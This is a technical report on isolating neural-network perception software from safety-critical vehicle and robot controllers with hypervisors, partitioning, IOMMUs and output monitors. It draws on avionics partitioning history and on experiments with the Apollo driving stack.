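# Containing learned software components through virtualisation and partitioning

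## What a learned component is and what partitioning is meant to contain

Partitioning means running several pieces of software on one computer so that a fault in one cannot spread to the rest. Avionics engineers developed it for aircraft, where functions of different importance may share a processor. Designers of vehicles, robots and drones now use it to contain neural networks, because nobody can yet guarantee how a large network will respond to every input.

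A car might use one computer both to detect obstacles and to control the brakes. A neural network detects pedestrians and vehicles in camera images that arrive through Linux, a general-purpose operating system. A small program controls the brakes and runs on a real-time operating system, which is built to finish each task by a known deadline. If both jobs have free use of the same memory and processor, a bug in the camera driver can overwrite the brake program's data, and a network that takes too long to process a difficult image can delay the brake program. A hypervisor, the layer of software that runs several operating systems on one machine and controls what hardware each can reach, can prevent both problems. But if the network misses a pedestrian and reports an empty road, on time and in the right format, the hypervisor will still deliver that report.

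Carmakers long avoided the problem by fitting more computers. A single car may contain dozens to a hundred control units, traditionally one for each control task, according to *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017), a paper on the open-source hypervisor Jailhouse. Some builders of autonomous machines likewise put the neural network on one platform and the safety-critical code on another. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues object in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that the duplicate hardware is a poor fit for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. The Jailhouse paper also describes industrial users who cannot do without Linux's features but have safety requirements that are hard to meet with it.

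### Why designers distrust the learned component

The term *learned component* covers the trained network and the libraries, drivers and operating system it depends on. It includes this supporting software because the software can crash, stall or be compromised by an attacker even when the network is sound.

The network itself is most likely to err on inputs unlike its training examples. It can also be deceived deliberately. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, an earlier proposal by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues from the same laboratory in Pisa, describes someone altering a stop sign so that the network fails to recognise it. Such alterations can be too small for a person to notice and still make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Nesti and colleagues point out that printed patches or objects placed in the scene can also deceive the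 network, so an attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer.

Biondi and colleagues judged formal verification too limited in scale to prove modern networks correct, and they found no settled way to measure how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests had covered. Both groups therefore make it a design rule to treat the network as untrustworthy, however good a particular network turns out to be, so that the safety argument never depends on the network's accuracy. Biondi and colleagues even say that certification can then leave the network out altogether, which is right only if the remaining software can keep the machine safe by itself.

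The software around the network is a separate concern. Frameworks such as TensorFlow do not follow the strict rules that certified safety-critical code does, such as the MISRA coding standard. Their size, their many third-party libraries, and an underlying operating system that may be connected to the internet each give an attacker more to target.

In May 2025, a Linux-based system for vehicles gained certification under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, according to Murrali (2025) in *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System*. This qualifies the usual further objection that Linux has no safety certificate. The certificate is for ASIL B, which Red Hat's *ISO 26262 ASIL B* places in the middle of the scale. Red Hat obtained it for a "safety element out of context", a part that assessors examine against assumed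 requirements before anyone has decided which vehicle will use it. A carmaker must still show that the assumptions fit the car, and the network and its framework need their own safety case.

The remaining difficulty is that running time is hard to predict. Deep-learning frameworks and the hardware that speeds them up are designed for good average performance, but a braking system depends on the worst case, because a brake command that arrives too late may be useless or even dangerous, however accurate it is. A graphics processor shortens the average response time but makes individual delays vary widely. Nesti and colleagues note that the variation grows when several networks share an accelerator and compete for its caches, buses and memory banks.

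### Hypervisors, partitions and trusted code

A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, in the processor's most privileged mode, with every operating system above it. A type 2 hypervisor runs as an application on an ordinary operating system and relies on it to manage memory and devices, so a flaw in that operating system is also a flaw in the containment. Nesti and colleagues explain that designers of mixed systems favour type 1 because its small code base offers less to attack and adds less overhead, and because its direct control of the hardware makes timing easier to predict. Jailhouse has features of both types. Linux starts first and loads the hypervisor, which then confines Linux along with everything else, so containment depends on Linux behaving correctly only until the handover.

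A *partition* is the set of memory, processor time and devices that the hypervisor assigns to one body of software. It is also called a domain, cell or virtual machine. The *untrusted partition* holds the learned component, and the design assumes that this partition may fail or be taken over by an attacker. The *critical partition* holds the functions that must keep working whatever happens in the untrusted one. In the car, Linux and the network go into the untrusted partition, and the brake program goes into the critical one.

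The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the containment to hold. In Biondi and colleagues' design, the software part consists of the hypervisor and the critical partition, the only components they assume to be certified. The processor is also included because it enforces the limits that the hypervisor sets. The main practical reason for keeping Linux out of the trusted computing base is that a smaller one is easier to examine.

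### From separate computers to one machine

The idea of imitating several computers on one comes from computer security. Around 1980, designers of secure military systems put all the security-critical code into one kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforced a single policy on the whole machine. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used a print queue to show a problem with this design. The program that manages the queue must read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. The policy forbids a program at that level to alter files at lower levels, so it cannot delete those files after printing them. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, and then had to verify each one along with the kernel, with no agreed account of what such a proof should show.

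Rushby's remedy was to design the system as if each function ran on its own machine, connected to the others only by the wires it needs. Most of the security then follows from physical separation. If users of different classifications share only a file server, only the file server has to be trusted. Rushby proposed a *separation kernel* to run this imaginary network on a single processor. Its only task is to ensure that the components "cannot distinguish this shared environment from a physically distributed one". The kernel keeps the components apart and provides the permitted channels between them, but it contains no security policy, so particular components must handle any security decisions the system requires.

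A working example already existed at a British defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. Its kernel occupied about five thousand words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and gave each partition (Rushby's term was "regime") a fixed region of memory. The regimes ran in turn, and each kept the processor until it yielded, so a regime stuck in an endless loop would have kept it indefinitely. Rushby considered this a reliability problem rather than a security problem, because the whole machine served one purpose. Such an arrangement is unacceptable for a brake program or an aircraft.

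Aircraft makers, by contrast, already had separate computers. In a federated architecture, the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each have their own. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for the US aviation authority and NASA, observed that this contains faults with almost no extra effort, because the functions share so little. It is also wasteful, because the major functions of a large transport aircraft could use as many as 50 processors. It makes for poor control too, because engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other in flight. The autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, and on some aircraft the two systems kept interfering with each other.

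Integrated modular avionics, the newer approach, runs several functions on a shared computer, so faults can spread in new ways. A faulty function might monopolise the processor, corrupt another function's memory or send commands to another's actuators. Rushby cites the Phobos I spacecraft, lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Sharing also makes certification harder, because if a fault in minor software can disable major software, the minor software needs the same level of assurance. Nobody can bring a neural network and its frameworks up to the standard of a flight control program, so designers must either keep them off the shared computer or partition it.

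Rushby judged partitioning by comparison with separate computers. Under his "Gold Standard", a partitioned system must provide "fault containment equivalent to an idealized system" in which each partition has "an independent processor and associated peripherals" and messages between partitions travel "on dedicated lines". Developers can't test software on an imaginary machine, so he gave a second version, which he credited to engineers at Rockwell Collins. It requires that the "behavior and performance of software in one partition" be "unaffected by the software in other partitions". A developer can check this by running a function with the other partitions empty or filled with dummies, and can then expect it to run the same way in service. Read literally, the second version forbids partitions to exchange anything, so, as Rushby acknowledged, "unaffected" must allow for intended messages.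 Formal work on noninterference addresses this difficulty.

He derived two requirements from the two kinds of hazard on a shared machine. Under *spatial partitioning*, software in one partition cannot change another's code or private data, or command its private devices. Under *temporal partitioning*, it cannot affect the service that another partition receives from shared resources, including how soon, how regularly and for how long that partition gets access. This report uses the terms *spatial isolation* and *temporal isolation*, which differ slightly from his. Under spatial isolation, a partition also cannot read another's memory unless the configuration allows it. Temporal isolation allows delay within a stated bound, because software on a shared memory bus can rarely avoid delay altogether.

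Whether it matters that one partition can read another's data depends on what the partitioning is for. Rushby says that an avionics partition may safely start with leftover values in some processor registers if it makes no assumptions about them. A security engineer would consider the same values a leak because they carry information from one partition to the next.

How much software must be correct for containment to hold depends on what the partitions run on. If they run on a full operating system, Rushby argued, containment relies on a great deal of that system's code. If they run on a minimal kernel and each brings its own operating system services, it relies only on the kernel and the hardware. Murrali reports that one use of the certified Linux for vehicles is to keep a carmaker's critical and non-critical applications apart. In that use, Linux is the full operating system beneath the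 partitions, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base and its certification matters much more.

Partitioning does not protect a function from the failure of the processor it runs on. The function would be just as vulnerable on its own computer, and the remedy in both cases is to duplicate the hardware.

### What separate computers never prevented

The functions of a federated aircraft were never wholly independent, because they sent one another data. Putting each computer in its own box did not stop it from receiving false readings, so the receiver had to be designed to protect the aircraft from them. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of a thrust reverser that uses sensor data from the engine controller. The reverser checks that the data are intact and recent, and does something safe if they stop or become corrupt. Rushby concluded that, with partitioning, a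 faulty component can harm the others only by supplying bad data or by doing its own job badly.

A perfect imitation of separate computers therefore gives no protection against bad data, because separate computers gave none. Even if the hypervisor had no flaws and the brake program had a processor to itself, the brake program would still receive the report of an empty road and have to determine whether to rely on it.

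Isolation makes that decision manageable. Rushby's report uses Concorde's tyres as an analogy. A tyre normally affects the aircraft through the wheels and the heat it gives off, but a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, a path that no list of its interfaces would include. When unpartitioned software fails, it can likewise damage parts of the system with which it has no declared connection. Partitioning removes those paths, so the engineer who designs the brake program has a short list of channels to consider. The cautious assumption is that anything may arrive on each channel, including messages that look malicious.

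Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection*, a set of slides for developers and certifiers, gives two definitions of protection from CAST-2, a paper by certification authorities. A component is *strictly protected* from another if nothing the other does has any effect on its operation. It is *safely protected* if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. A brake program that acts on a network's reports cannot be strictly protected from the network, because its operation is supposed to change with those reports. It can be safely protected, but only if it or something else in the critical partition limits what a false report can do.

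Rushby's 1981 paper described a case of this kind, a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. Message headers have to bypass the encryption unit in readable form, and the software that sends them was too large and complex to verify, so it might have hidden secret text in the headers. The separation kernel could guarantee that there was no other path around the encryption. On the permitted path, the design added a small verified program, the censor, to check that whatever passed looked like a header. A fairly simple censor could reduce the capacity for illicit messages to an acceptable level, though not to zero. A learned component poses the same problem as that large program, and checking its output is harder because a wrong obstacle report looks exactly like a right one.

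### Six ways to fail

The table applies this to the car. A *shared channel* is a declared path between partitions, usually a region of memory that both can reach. A *timing channel* is an undeclared path that leaks information through how long operations take. A *value failure* is an output that arrives on time and in the right format but is wrong.

| Failure | Example in the car | Does isolation address it? | What still reaches the brake program |
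|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Linux stops | Yes | Silence: no more obstacle reports |
| Hang | The network's software enters an endless loop | Yes, if the hypervisor can take back the processor or each partition has its own | Silence, or late reports |
| Memory corruption | A camera driver writes outside its own data | Yes, if the limits bind devices as well as processors | Arbitrary contents in the shared channel |
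| Overuse of shared hardware | The network saturates the memory bus | In part: extra controls can bound the delay | Slower running, up to that bound |
| Takeover by an attacker | An intruder gains control of Linux | Yes for tampering, if the trusted computing base has no flaw to exploit; spying is harder to stop | Messages of the intruder's choosing; possible leaks through timing channels |
| Value failure | The network reports an empty road when a pedestrian is there | No | The wrong report |

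Isolation protects other components from a failed one but does not replace the failed component's work. If an isolated obstacle-detection network crashes or hangs, the brakes still work, but the car can no longer detect obstacles. Biondi and colleagues therefore place a watchdog in the critical partition. It hands control to a simpler controller when the network's output is late or missing.

Partitioning stops a component from corrupting another partition's private memory, but it does not protect the contents of a buffer that the two partitions share. Rushby warned that the receiver must assume the sender can write anything anywhere in a shared buffer whenever the sender is running. A brake program that reads a message length from the buffer and uses it without checking it can still overrun its own memory, even though the partitioning is intact.

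Partitioning only partly prevents overuse of shared hardware, because dividing up memory does not divide the bus that leads to it. In Jailhouse, each cell can access only its own share of the hardware, but all cells still share the system bus. When one partition slows another through shared hardware, this is called *interference*. Nesti and colleagues use a hypervisor that divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each partition, which they say reduces interference.

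An attacker can also cause a value failure without taking over any software, as the altered stop sign does without crossing a boundary or breaking any code. Conversely, an intruder who controls Linux can send plausible but false obstacle positions, which look the same to the brake program as the output of a network that has misread the image. To catch either, the critical partition needs an independent basis for judging what it receives, such as a sensor that the untrusted partition cannot reach or a limit on speed or distance that no safe command would break. An output monitor, the check that decides whether the learned component's output may be used, can be no better than the independent basis it has.

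## Deciding which functions, sensors and actuators each partition gets

The way the designer divides the hardware between partitions determines what the output monitor can use, independently of the learned component, to check that component's outputs. The designer therefore starts with what each function must still do after a failure and assigns processors and devices accordingly.

### From a list of functions to a list of devices

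The designer first lists every function the computer performs and records what each one reads, what it controls, how quickly it must respond and which software it needs. The car's list would include detecting obstacles, planning a path, controlling the brakes and running the driver's display. It should also include tasks such as starting the computer, setting its clocks and installing updates, because a fault in one of these can affect every other function.

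The designer then writes down what each function must still do if the learned component fails in any of the six ways, from a crash to a value failure. These failures can affect the brake program in three ways: the obstacle reports stop, the reports are wrong, or the program runs more slowly. The designer might require the program to stop the car using radar if no report arrives for 200 milliseconds, to brake when the radar shows an object that the network has missed, and to finish every 10-millisecond cycle on time even when Linux saturates the memory bus. If a blank driver's display is acceptable, the display can stay in the untrusted partition. The designer should also note any function that holds keys or private data, because an attacker may want to spy as well as interfere.

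Next, the designer places each function in a partition. *A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving* gives three conditions for putting a function in the critical partition: it is highly safety-critical, it is suitable for certification, and it doesn't need complex software or drivers that a real-time operating system lacks. Brake control can meet all three. Obstacle detection is highly safety-critical, but it relies on a neural network and on Linux, so it fails the other two. The designer has to leave it in the untrusted partition and give the critical partition a simpler function that can keep the car safe without it. If no such function exists, partitioning can't make the car safe, and the designer must restrict what the car does, for instance by lowering its top speed.

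Static partitioning gives each partition whole processor cores and a fixed region of memory before the system starts work. According to *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021), a survey of industrial practice, safety-critical systems often use hypervisors that partition statically because they are less prone to failure through misconfiguration and usually add less overhead. Engineers can analyse each operating system almost as if it had its own computer, although they must allow extra time for contention in the caches and on the memory bus. The drawback is that some hardware sits idle. *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V* (2022) states that the method assumes a machine with more processing power than its workloads need, and *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) lists low utilisation among the method's characteristics.

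The designer can assign sensors, accelerators and actuators by starting from the responses the system must make. If the brake program must use radar to stop the car, the critical partition needs the radar, the brake actuator and everything that connects them to its processor. Any actuator that can cause harm belongs to the critical partition alone. The untrusted partition can have the remaining devices, including the accelerator that runs the neural network.

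Sometimes both partitions need the same sensor. Jailhouse can give two cells access to one device's control registers, but it leaves the guests to coordinate their use of the device, according to *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)*. An untrusted guest might not cooperate, and could switch the sensor off or change its settings. It is safer for only the critical partition to control the sensor and for it to send copies of the readings to the neural network, as Nesti and colleagues do with a pendulum's position encoders and a rover's lidar.

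### The 2019 architecture

Biondi and colleagues proposed such an allocation in 2019 as a general design for machines controlled by neural networks. Only the critical partition can reach the actuators. The untrusted partition gets most high-performance sensors (such as high-resolution 3D cameras), the fast buses and network interfaces that connect them, and complex accelerators such as graphics processors. It gets this hardware because, in most cases, only general-purpose systems such as Linux have the drivers. Both partitions can read older, simpler sensors, which typically connect through peripherals such as analogue-to-digital converters and need no complex software.

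This allocation limits the information available to the fallback controller. *Deep Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, an earlier set of slides by Casini, Biondi and Buttazzo, proposed pairing each network with a conventional algorithm, such as an image filter, that would check the network's behaviour and redirect the car to a safe action, such as stopping in an empty space. An image filter in the critical partition would need camera images, but under the 2019 allocation those images arrive through Linux, where an intruder could alter them. The critical partition therefore has to find an empty space with simple sensors or use a less demanding action.

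The main controller runs in the untrusted partition and consists of several neural networks with different designs or training data. They take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, and software in the critical partition combines their outputs by voting. Voting can correct an error that only one network makes, but it does not protect against a crash or takeover of Linux, which affects all the networks at once.

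The critical partition also contains the output monitor and the fallback controller. The monitor checks the networks' commands against readings from the sensors it can access, and switches to the fallback controller if a command looks dangerous or arrives late. The fallback controller must be able to keep the machine safe for any sensor input.

Two more monitors run in the hypervisor, where software in the untrusted partition cannot tamper with them. The health monitor detects crashes in the untrusted partition and tests memory and devices. The security monitor looks for intrusions, for example by checking whether a program is following a sequence of instructions that its code allows. Either can force a switch to the fallback controller without waiting for the output monitor. But both enlarge the trusted computing base, and a false alarm from either takes control away from the networks.

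An optional simulator predicts where the networks' commands will lead. Its warnings might come early enough for the machine to continue at reduced capability instead of having to stop. The simulator needs its own copy of the networks, so Biondi and colleagues put it in the untrusted partition. An intruder who controls Linux can suppress the warnings, so the safety argument cannot rely on them.

The untrusted partition also contains software that schedules the networks so that their response times have a known limit. Biondi and colleagues use that limit to set the watchdog in the critical partition, which makes it less likely to treat a normal delay as a failure. But the designer must work out the longest safe wait from how quickly the machine can get into danger, without relying on any guarantee from untrusted software.

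Biondi and colleagues thought the output monitor was probably the hardest part to build and called its design a "widely open" problem. Existing methods either did not suit complex machines or were so cautious that they would seldom let the networks drive. They suggested using a small neural network as the monitor, because recognising a bad command may be much simpler than computing a good one and engineers might be able to verify a small network fully. They also left open how to simulate complex surroundings accurately, how to make networks run predictably on accelerators, and how to choose the hypervisor's monitors and connect them to the switch. They proposed the overall design but did not implement it.

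### Splitting the Apollo driving software

Belluardo and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tried the approach in 2021 on Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving framework. Apollo normally runs entirely on Linux. Its perception component finds obstacles and reads traffic lights, prediction estimates where the obstacles will go, localisation works out the car's position, and planning chooses a path. The control component turns that path into commands, and another component sends them over the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. Two more components, monitor and guardian, check for failures and stop the car.

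The full design moves control, CAN communication and the guardian to Erika, a small real-time operating system used in cars. Perception, prediction, localisation, planning and the driver's display stay on Linux. Planning is the most consequential of these because it chooses the path that the control component follows. If that path leads into a wall, even a perfectly working control component will steer the car along it unless something else in the critical partition rejects the path.

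The prototype moved only the control component to Erika, because the researchers had no car and Apollo does not run its usual CAN component or its guardian in simulation. They instead connected Apollo to a driving simulator on a second computer. Moving even this one component was difficult. It depended on four libraries written for Linux. The researchers removed the logging library and adapted the other three, including a message-formatting library that relied on a Linux threading feature that Erika lacks. The component also read its settings from files, so they built a small file system into the program. The resulting program was about 6 megabytes and overwrote memory Erika needed to start, so they had to rearrange Erika's memory layout.

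Because of these difficulties, a designer should list the software each function needs before assigning it to a partition. Any libraries needed by a function in the critical partition become part of the trusted computing base and must be certified. A small, newly written controller may therefore be cheaper to certify than an existing one with its libraries.

Belluardo and colleagues ran the original and divided versions for 15 minutes each to see whether the split slowed the system down. They measured the time from the arrival of a planning, localisation or vehicle-status message to the resulting control command. The spread of delays was very similar in both versions, which suggests that moving control to another partition need not make the software noticeably slower. They left analysing worst-case delay to future work, and these measurements did not test isolation.

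The prototype could not have provided that isolation because its control component still depended on Linux. It ran Erika as a guest on a Linux host using KVM, a type 2 hypervisor, which the researchers chose because it was convenient for building a demonstrator. The full design needs a hypervisor beneath both Linux and Erika.

The researchers did not build the fallback controller either. They wanted it to do more than Apollo's existing guardian, which brakes hard if the ultrasonic sensors fail or detect an obstacle and otherwise stops the car gently. It would use sensors, such as radar, that Erika could manage without Linux.

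### Separate boards, a hypervisor, a microkernel or containers

Designers can keep the two sides apart with a hypervisor, separate boards, a microkernel or containers. A microkernel is a very small operating system core that leaves services such as drivers to separate programs. Containers give each group of programs its own view of files, memory and network, but all containers share one operating system kernel.

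| Option | What the two sides share | What the critical function must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | The link between them, and perhaps a power supply or sensor | Its own board and software, including the code that reads the link | Duplicate hardware, with more weight and power use |
| Static partitioning hypervisor | Processor chip, caches, memory bus, often clock and power controls | The chip, firmware, hypervisor and any privileged partition | Idle cores, slower interrupts, work to move functions |
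| Microkernel | The same hardware | The chip, firmware, microkernel and the services the function uses | Slower interrupts and more work to build the system |
| Containers | The same hardware, plus the Linux kernel and its drivers | All of that kernel and any software that manages the containers | Little extra hardware, but a very large trusted computing base |

Martins and Pinto (2023) measured some of these overheads in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*. They tested the hypervisors Jailhouse, Bao and Xen, and the microkernel seL4 combined with a program that lets it run virtual machines. On a four-core board, automotive and industrial benchmarks ran less than 1% slower under the three hypervisors than on bare hardware, and up to 7% slower under seL4.

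The difference was larger for interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor's attention. An interrupt took about 0.2 microseconds to reach a program on bare hardware, 0.84 under Bao, 1.09 under Jailhouse, 2.8 under Xen and 9.4 under seL4. Apollo's control component runs every 10 milliseconds, about a thousand times the longest of these delays. For such a controller, the delay added by a microkernel such as seL4 may be acceptable. However, the measurements come from an otherwise idle machine, and interference lengthens the delays considerably.

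Start-up delays can be far longer. A small real-time system took 1.7 seconds to start on bare hardware and about the same alone under Bao. When Linux started alongside it, the small system took 5.7 seconds under Bao, 6.9 under Xen and 9.3 under seL4. The boot software spends most of that time loading Linux's much larger files. If the brakes must work within two seconds of power-on, the designer has to make the critical partition load first.

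Martins and Pinto also counted lines of code. Bao has about 8,400, Jailhouse about 12,000 including its Linux driver, and Xen about 67,000 even with most features switched off. The seL4 kernel has about 15,000, and the program that runs a virtual machine on it adds 40,000. Each virtual machine has its own copy of that program, and a fault in the copy that serves Linux does not endanger the critical partition, so the kernel's lines are the only code that both partitions must trust. Researchers have produced formal proofs for the kernel, but when Martins and Pinto wrote, those proofs did not cover machines using several cores.

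Jailhouse has less code than seL4 but gives Linux a special role. According to *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), the first Jailhouse partition, called the root cell, runs Linux, holds every resource that Jailhouse can share with the other partitions (cells), and cannot be removed. Linux helps manage the other cells even after the hypervisor takes over, so Martins and Pinto consider the root cell arguably part of every partition's trusted computing base. Putting the neural network there would give the least trusted software a privileged position. A designer can instead run the network on a second Linux in an ordinary cell and keep the root cell as small as possible, but this requires at least one more processor core.

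Containers suit software that already runs on Linux and needs its drivers. Apollo's standard release uses containers. They can separate one program's files and libraries from another's, but a fault in the shared kernel can stop every container. A certified Linux gives better grounds for trusting that kernel, although the containers still share it. Containers are therefore better suited to divisions inside the untrusted partition, such as separating the driver's display from the network, than to isolating the brakes.

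Separate boards remain the strongest choice if the machine has room for them, because they remove interference through shared caches and memory. If there is no room, a static hypervisor suits a critical function that needs fast interrupts, and a microkernel is attractive when the main concern is an attacker and the function can tolerate a few more microseconds of delay.

### Mistakes that join the partitions again

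A plan that looks sound can still leave the critical partition dependent on the untrusted one, most directly when the critical partition lacks a sensor it needs. In the Apollo prototype, the control component on Erika received both the planned path and the car's position from Linux. Even if a hypervisor had kept Erika running after Linux crashed, the control component would have had no new path and no current position. For each response that must survive a failure, the designer can find such gaps by tracing every input it needs back to a physical sensor. If the trace passes through the untrusted partition, the response will not work when that partition fails.

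The designer should trace the path forward to the actuators in the same way. In the prototype, control commands went back to Linux, which forwarded them to the simulated car, so Linux could have altered or discarded them. The full design prevents this by moving the CAN component to Erika. But if Linux keeps another connection to the same CAN bus, it may be able to send commands that look like the brake program's. The designer must remove that connection or block such commands with a device between Linux and the bus.

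Clock, reset and power controls are easier to overlook. A device needs a clock signal and power to work, and many chips group the controls for several devices together. A hypervisor grants access to memory in blocks, typically of at least 4 kilobytes. If the controls for the radar's interface and the camera's interface share a block, the hypervisor cannot give Linux direct access to one set of controls without the other. Martins and Pinto add that some chips leave these settings to a separate management processor that does not distinguish between partitions. A request from Linux to that processor could then switch off a device that belongs to the brake program. The hypervisor can check each request instead, but it then needs drivers for the controls, which make it larger.

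STMicroelectronics' *How to configure system resources on STM32MP2* warns of a fault of this kind on a chip that combines large processors for Linux with a small one for real-time work. If the configuration assigns a device to the Linux processors while the small processor is using it, and a certain access filter is on, the hardware stops the device's clock whenever the Linux processors go into a deep sleep. The program on the small processor then hangs or suffers a bus fault. On the same chip, the clock switches for several groups of input and output pins share one register, so one processor could undo another's change by writing back an old copy. To prevent this, STMicroelectronics supplies a hardware lock that every program has to use. Both faults can occur without a hypervisor, and a hypervisor that divided only memory and devices would not prevent them.

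Partitions must share some devices. The interrupt controller, which directs signals from devices to processors, usually serves the whole chip. *Violet* (2026), a hypervisor for RISC-V processors, gives each guest direct access to its own devices but makes an exception for this controller. The designer should list such exceptions and check how the hypervisor handles each one, because the code that does this helps isolate the partitions.

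### A written containment claim

The finished allocation should lead to a claim that someone else can check. The claim needs to state what the untrusted partition cannot do, what the critical partition will do without it, and which assumptions both statements depend on. Engineers then have to prove, test or monitor each assumption. For the car, with a radar and wheel-speed sensors in the critical partition, the claim might read as follows.

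> No software in the Linux partition, including an attacker's, can read or change the brake program's memory, command the brakes, alter the settings of the radar or wheel-speed sensors, or make the brake program miss the deadline of its 10-millisecond cycle. If obstacle reports stop, arrive late or contradict the radar, the brake program stops the car using only the radar and wheel-speed sensors. We assume that the processor and its memory protection work as the manufacturer documents, and that the firmware, boot software and hypervisor contain no exploitable fault and load the configuration our engineers reviewed. We also assume that Linux cannot change the clock, reset, power or pin settings of any device the brake program uses, or slow the brake program by more than the margin in our timing analysis. Finally, we assume that the brake program checks every message before using it, that the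 radar detects every obstacle the car must stop for, early enough at the speeds we permit, and that stopping is safe wherever the car drives. The claim does not cover failure of the shared processor or power supply, leaks through timing channels, or needless stops, which an intruder in Linux can cause at will.

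## Separating memory, devices and processor time

The containment claim for the car is that no software in the Linux partition can read or change the brake program's memory. The hypervisor enforces this by writing tables in advance, and the hardware checks each memory access against them. If the hypervisor inspected every access itself, the machine would be extremely slow. Devices that can access memory on their own need a separate set of tables. Processor time needs a different method, because a partition can do harm by not giving up the processor.

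### What happens when Linux touches an address

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. An operating system keeps a page table that translates these into physical addresses in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes long. On a machine without a hypervisor, the Linux kernel can write any physical address into its page table, so a kernel bug or an intruder who controls the kernel can reach all of memory.

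A hypervisor adds another translation. Suppose the camera driver writes a value to a virtual address:

1. The processor looks up the address in Linux's page table. The result is a *guest physical address*, which Linux treats as a real location in memory.
2. The processor looks up the guest physical address in a *second-stage table*, which the hypervisor wrote. This table gives the real location and states whether Linux may read it, write to it or run code from it.
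3. If the table permits the write, the processor carries it out without involving the hypervisor. If the table has no entry for the address, or forbids writing, the processor halts the instruction and hands control to the hypervisor. This is called a *trap*.

The second-stage table for Linux has no entry that maps to the brake program's memory, so Linux cannot reach that memory whatever it writes in its own page table. The second-stage table also has no entry that maps to the memory holding the table itself, so Linux cannot edit it.

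The hypervisor code that manages these tables can be very small. *The Quest-V Separation Kernel for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Li, West and Missimer, 2013) describes a system for Intel processors that gives each partition its own monitor, trusted code that manages that partition's second-stage table. Each monitor's code fits into 4 kilobytes, and the table for a partition with a gigabyte of memory takes another 12 kilobytes.

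Translating addresses twice takes longer. The processor caches recent translations, but when it has to look one up, the second stage can multiply the number of memory accesses by up to four, according to Martins and Pinto. Large pages of 2 megabytes make these lookups rarer. With large pages, they measured an overhead of less than 1% for Jailhouse, Bao and Xen. With small pages, the overhead rose to within about two percentage points of seL4's.

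The same tables also control access to most devices, because a device's control registers usually appear at memory addresses. The hypervisor gives Linux access to the camera interface by including the page that holds its registers, and denies it access to the radar by leaving out the radar's page. Intel-compatible processors can also reach devices through numbered ports. Quest-V gives the processor a list of the ports that each partition may use, and an attempt to use any other port causes a trap.

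### Devices that write to memory by themselves

The camera interface writes images into memory itself, so the processor doesn't spend time copying them. This is called *direct memory access*, or DMA. The driver writes a destination address into one of the interface's registers, and the interface then writes the image to that address.

The second-stage table cannot protect the brake program from this. It allows Linux to write to the camera interface's register and does not check which number Linux writes there. If that number is the address of the brake program's memory, the camera interface will overwrite the brake program with pixels, although no instruction in Linux accessed that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, calls this kind of attack a confused deputy, because the attacker uses a device's access rights. *DICE* (2020), a paper on testing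 device software, points out that a device with unrestricted DMA can give an attacker full control of the computer.

A Linux driver normally gives devices guest physical addresses, which may differ from the real ones. A device that treats such an address as real can write to another partition's memory, even with no attacker and no bug in the driver. Li and colleagues changed Linux to correct the addresses it gives to devices. This lets an uncompromised driver work correctly, but a compromised driver can skip the correction.

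The remedy is an *input-output memory management unit*, or IOMMU, which sits between the devices and memory. Arm calls its version a system memory management unit. Each DMA request carries an identifier for the device that made it. The hypervisor assigns every device to a protection domain, as *Dynamic Partitioning of Physical Memory Among Virtual Machines, ASMI* (2015) describes for Intel's hardware. The IOMMU then uses that domain's table to translate the address or block the request. For the camera interface, the hypervisor supplies a table that matches Linux's second-stage table, so the driver can keep using guest physical addresses and the camera interface can reach only memory that Linux can reach.

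A designer should therefore check that an IOMMU covers every DMA device in the untrusted partition, especially the accelerator that runs the neural network, which may read images and write results through DMA. Some chips lack this coverage. When the Jailhouse developers ported their hypervisor to RISC-V in 2022, the architecture's IOMMU specification was still unfinished. *Static Hardware Partitioning on RISC-V* concludes that a partition could not use DMA devices without heavy hypervisor intervention. On such a chip, trusted software has to operate the device and copy the data for Linux, which adds a driver to the trusted computing base.

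An IOMMU protects memory only if it is configured correctly. *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a study of information leaks through IOMMUs, attributes earlier attacks that bypassed them to misconfiguration or software flaws. At start-up, a device may act before the IOMMU is on, so the boot software should switch on the IOMMU, with all requests blocked, before it lets any device use DMA. An IOMMU also controls access in whole pages. If a camera buffer shares a page with the hypervisor's own data, the camera interface can reach both, so DMA buffers need pages to themselves.

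Some chips use one DMA controller to move data for several devices. If all its requests carry the same identifier, the IOMMU cannot distinguish the radar's transfers from the camera's. The designer then has to put the controller in the critical partition or find another way to move the radar's data.

### Interrupts, clocks and power

On many Arm chips, a part of the shared interrupt controller called the distributor sets each interrupt's priority and routes it to a core. If Linux could write to the distributor freely, it could turn off the radar's interrupts or send a stream of camera interrupts to the brake program's core.

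The hypervisor prevents this by leaving the distributor out of Linux's second-stage table. When Linux tries to change a setting, the access traps to the hypervisor, which works out what Linux was trying to write and makes the change only if the interrupt belongs to Linux. To work out the write, the hypervisor may have to interpret data that Linux controls. On RISC-V, for example, Bao reads the trapped instruction from the guest's memory and decodes it in software, according to *A First Look at RISC-V Virtualization from an Embedded Systems Perspective* (2021). Testers should give this code particular attention because an intruder in Linux can choose its input.

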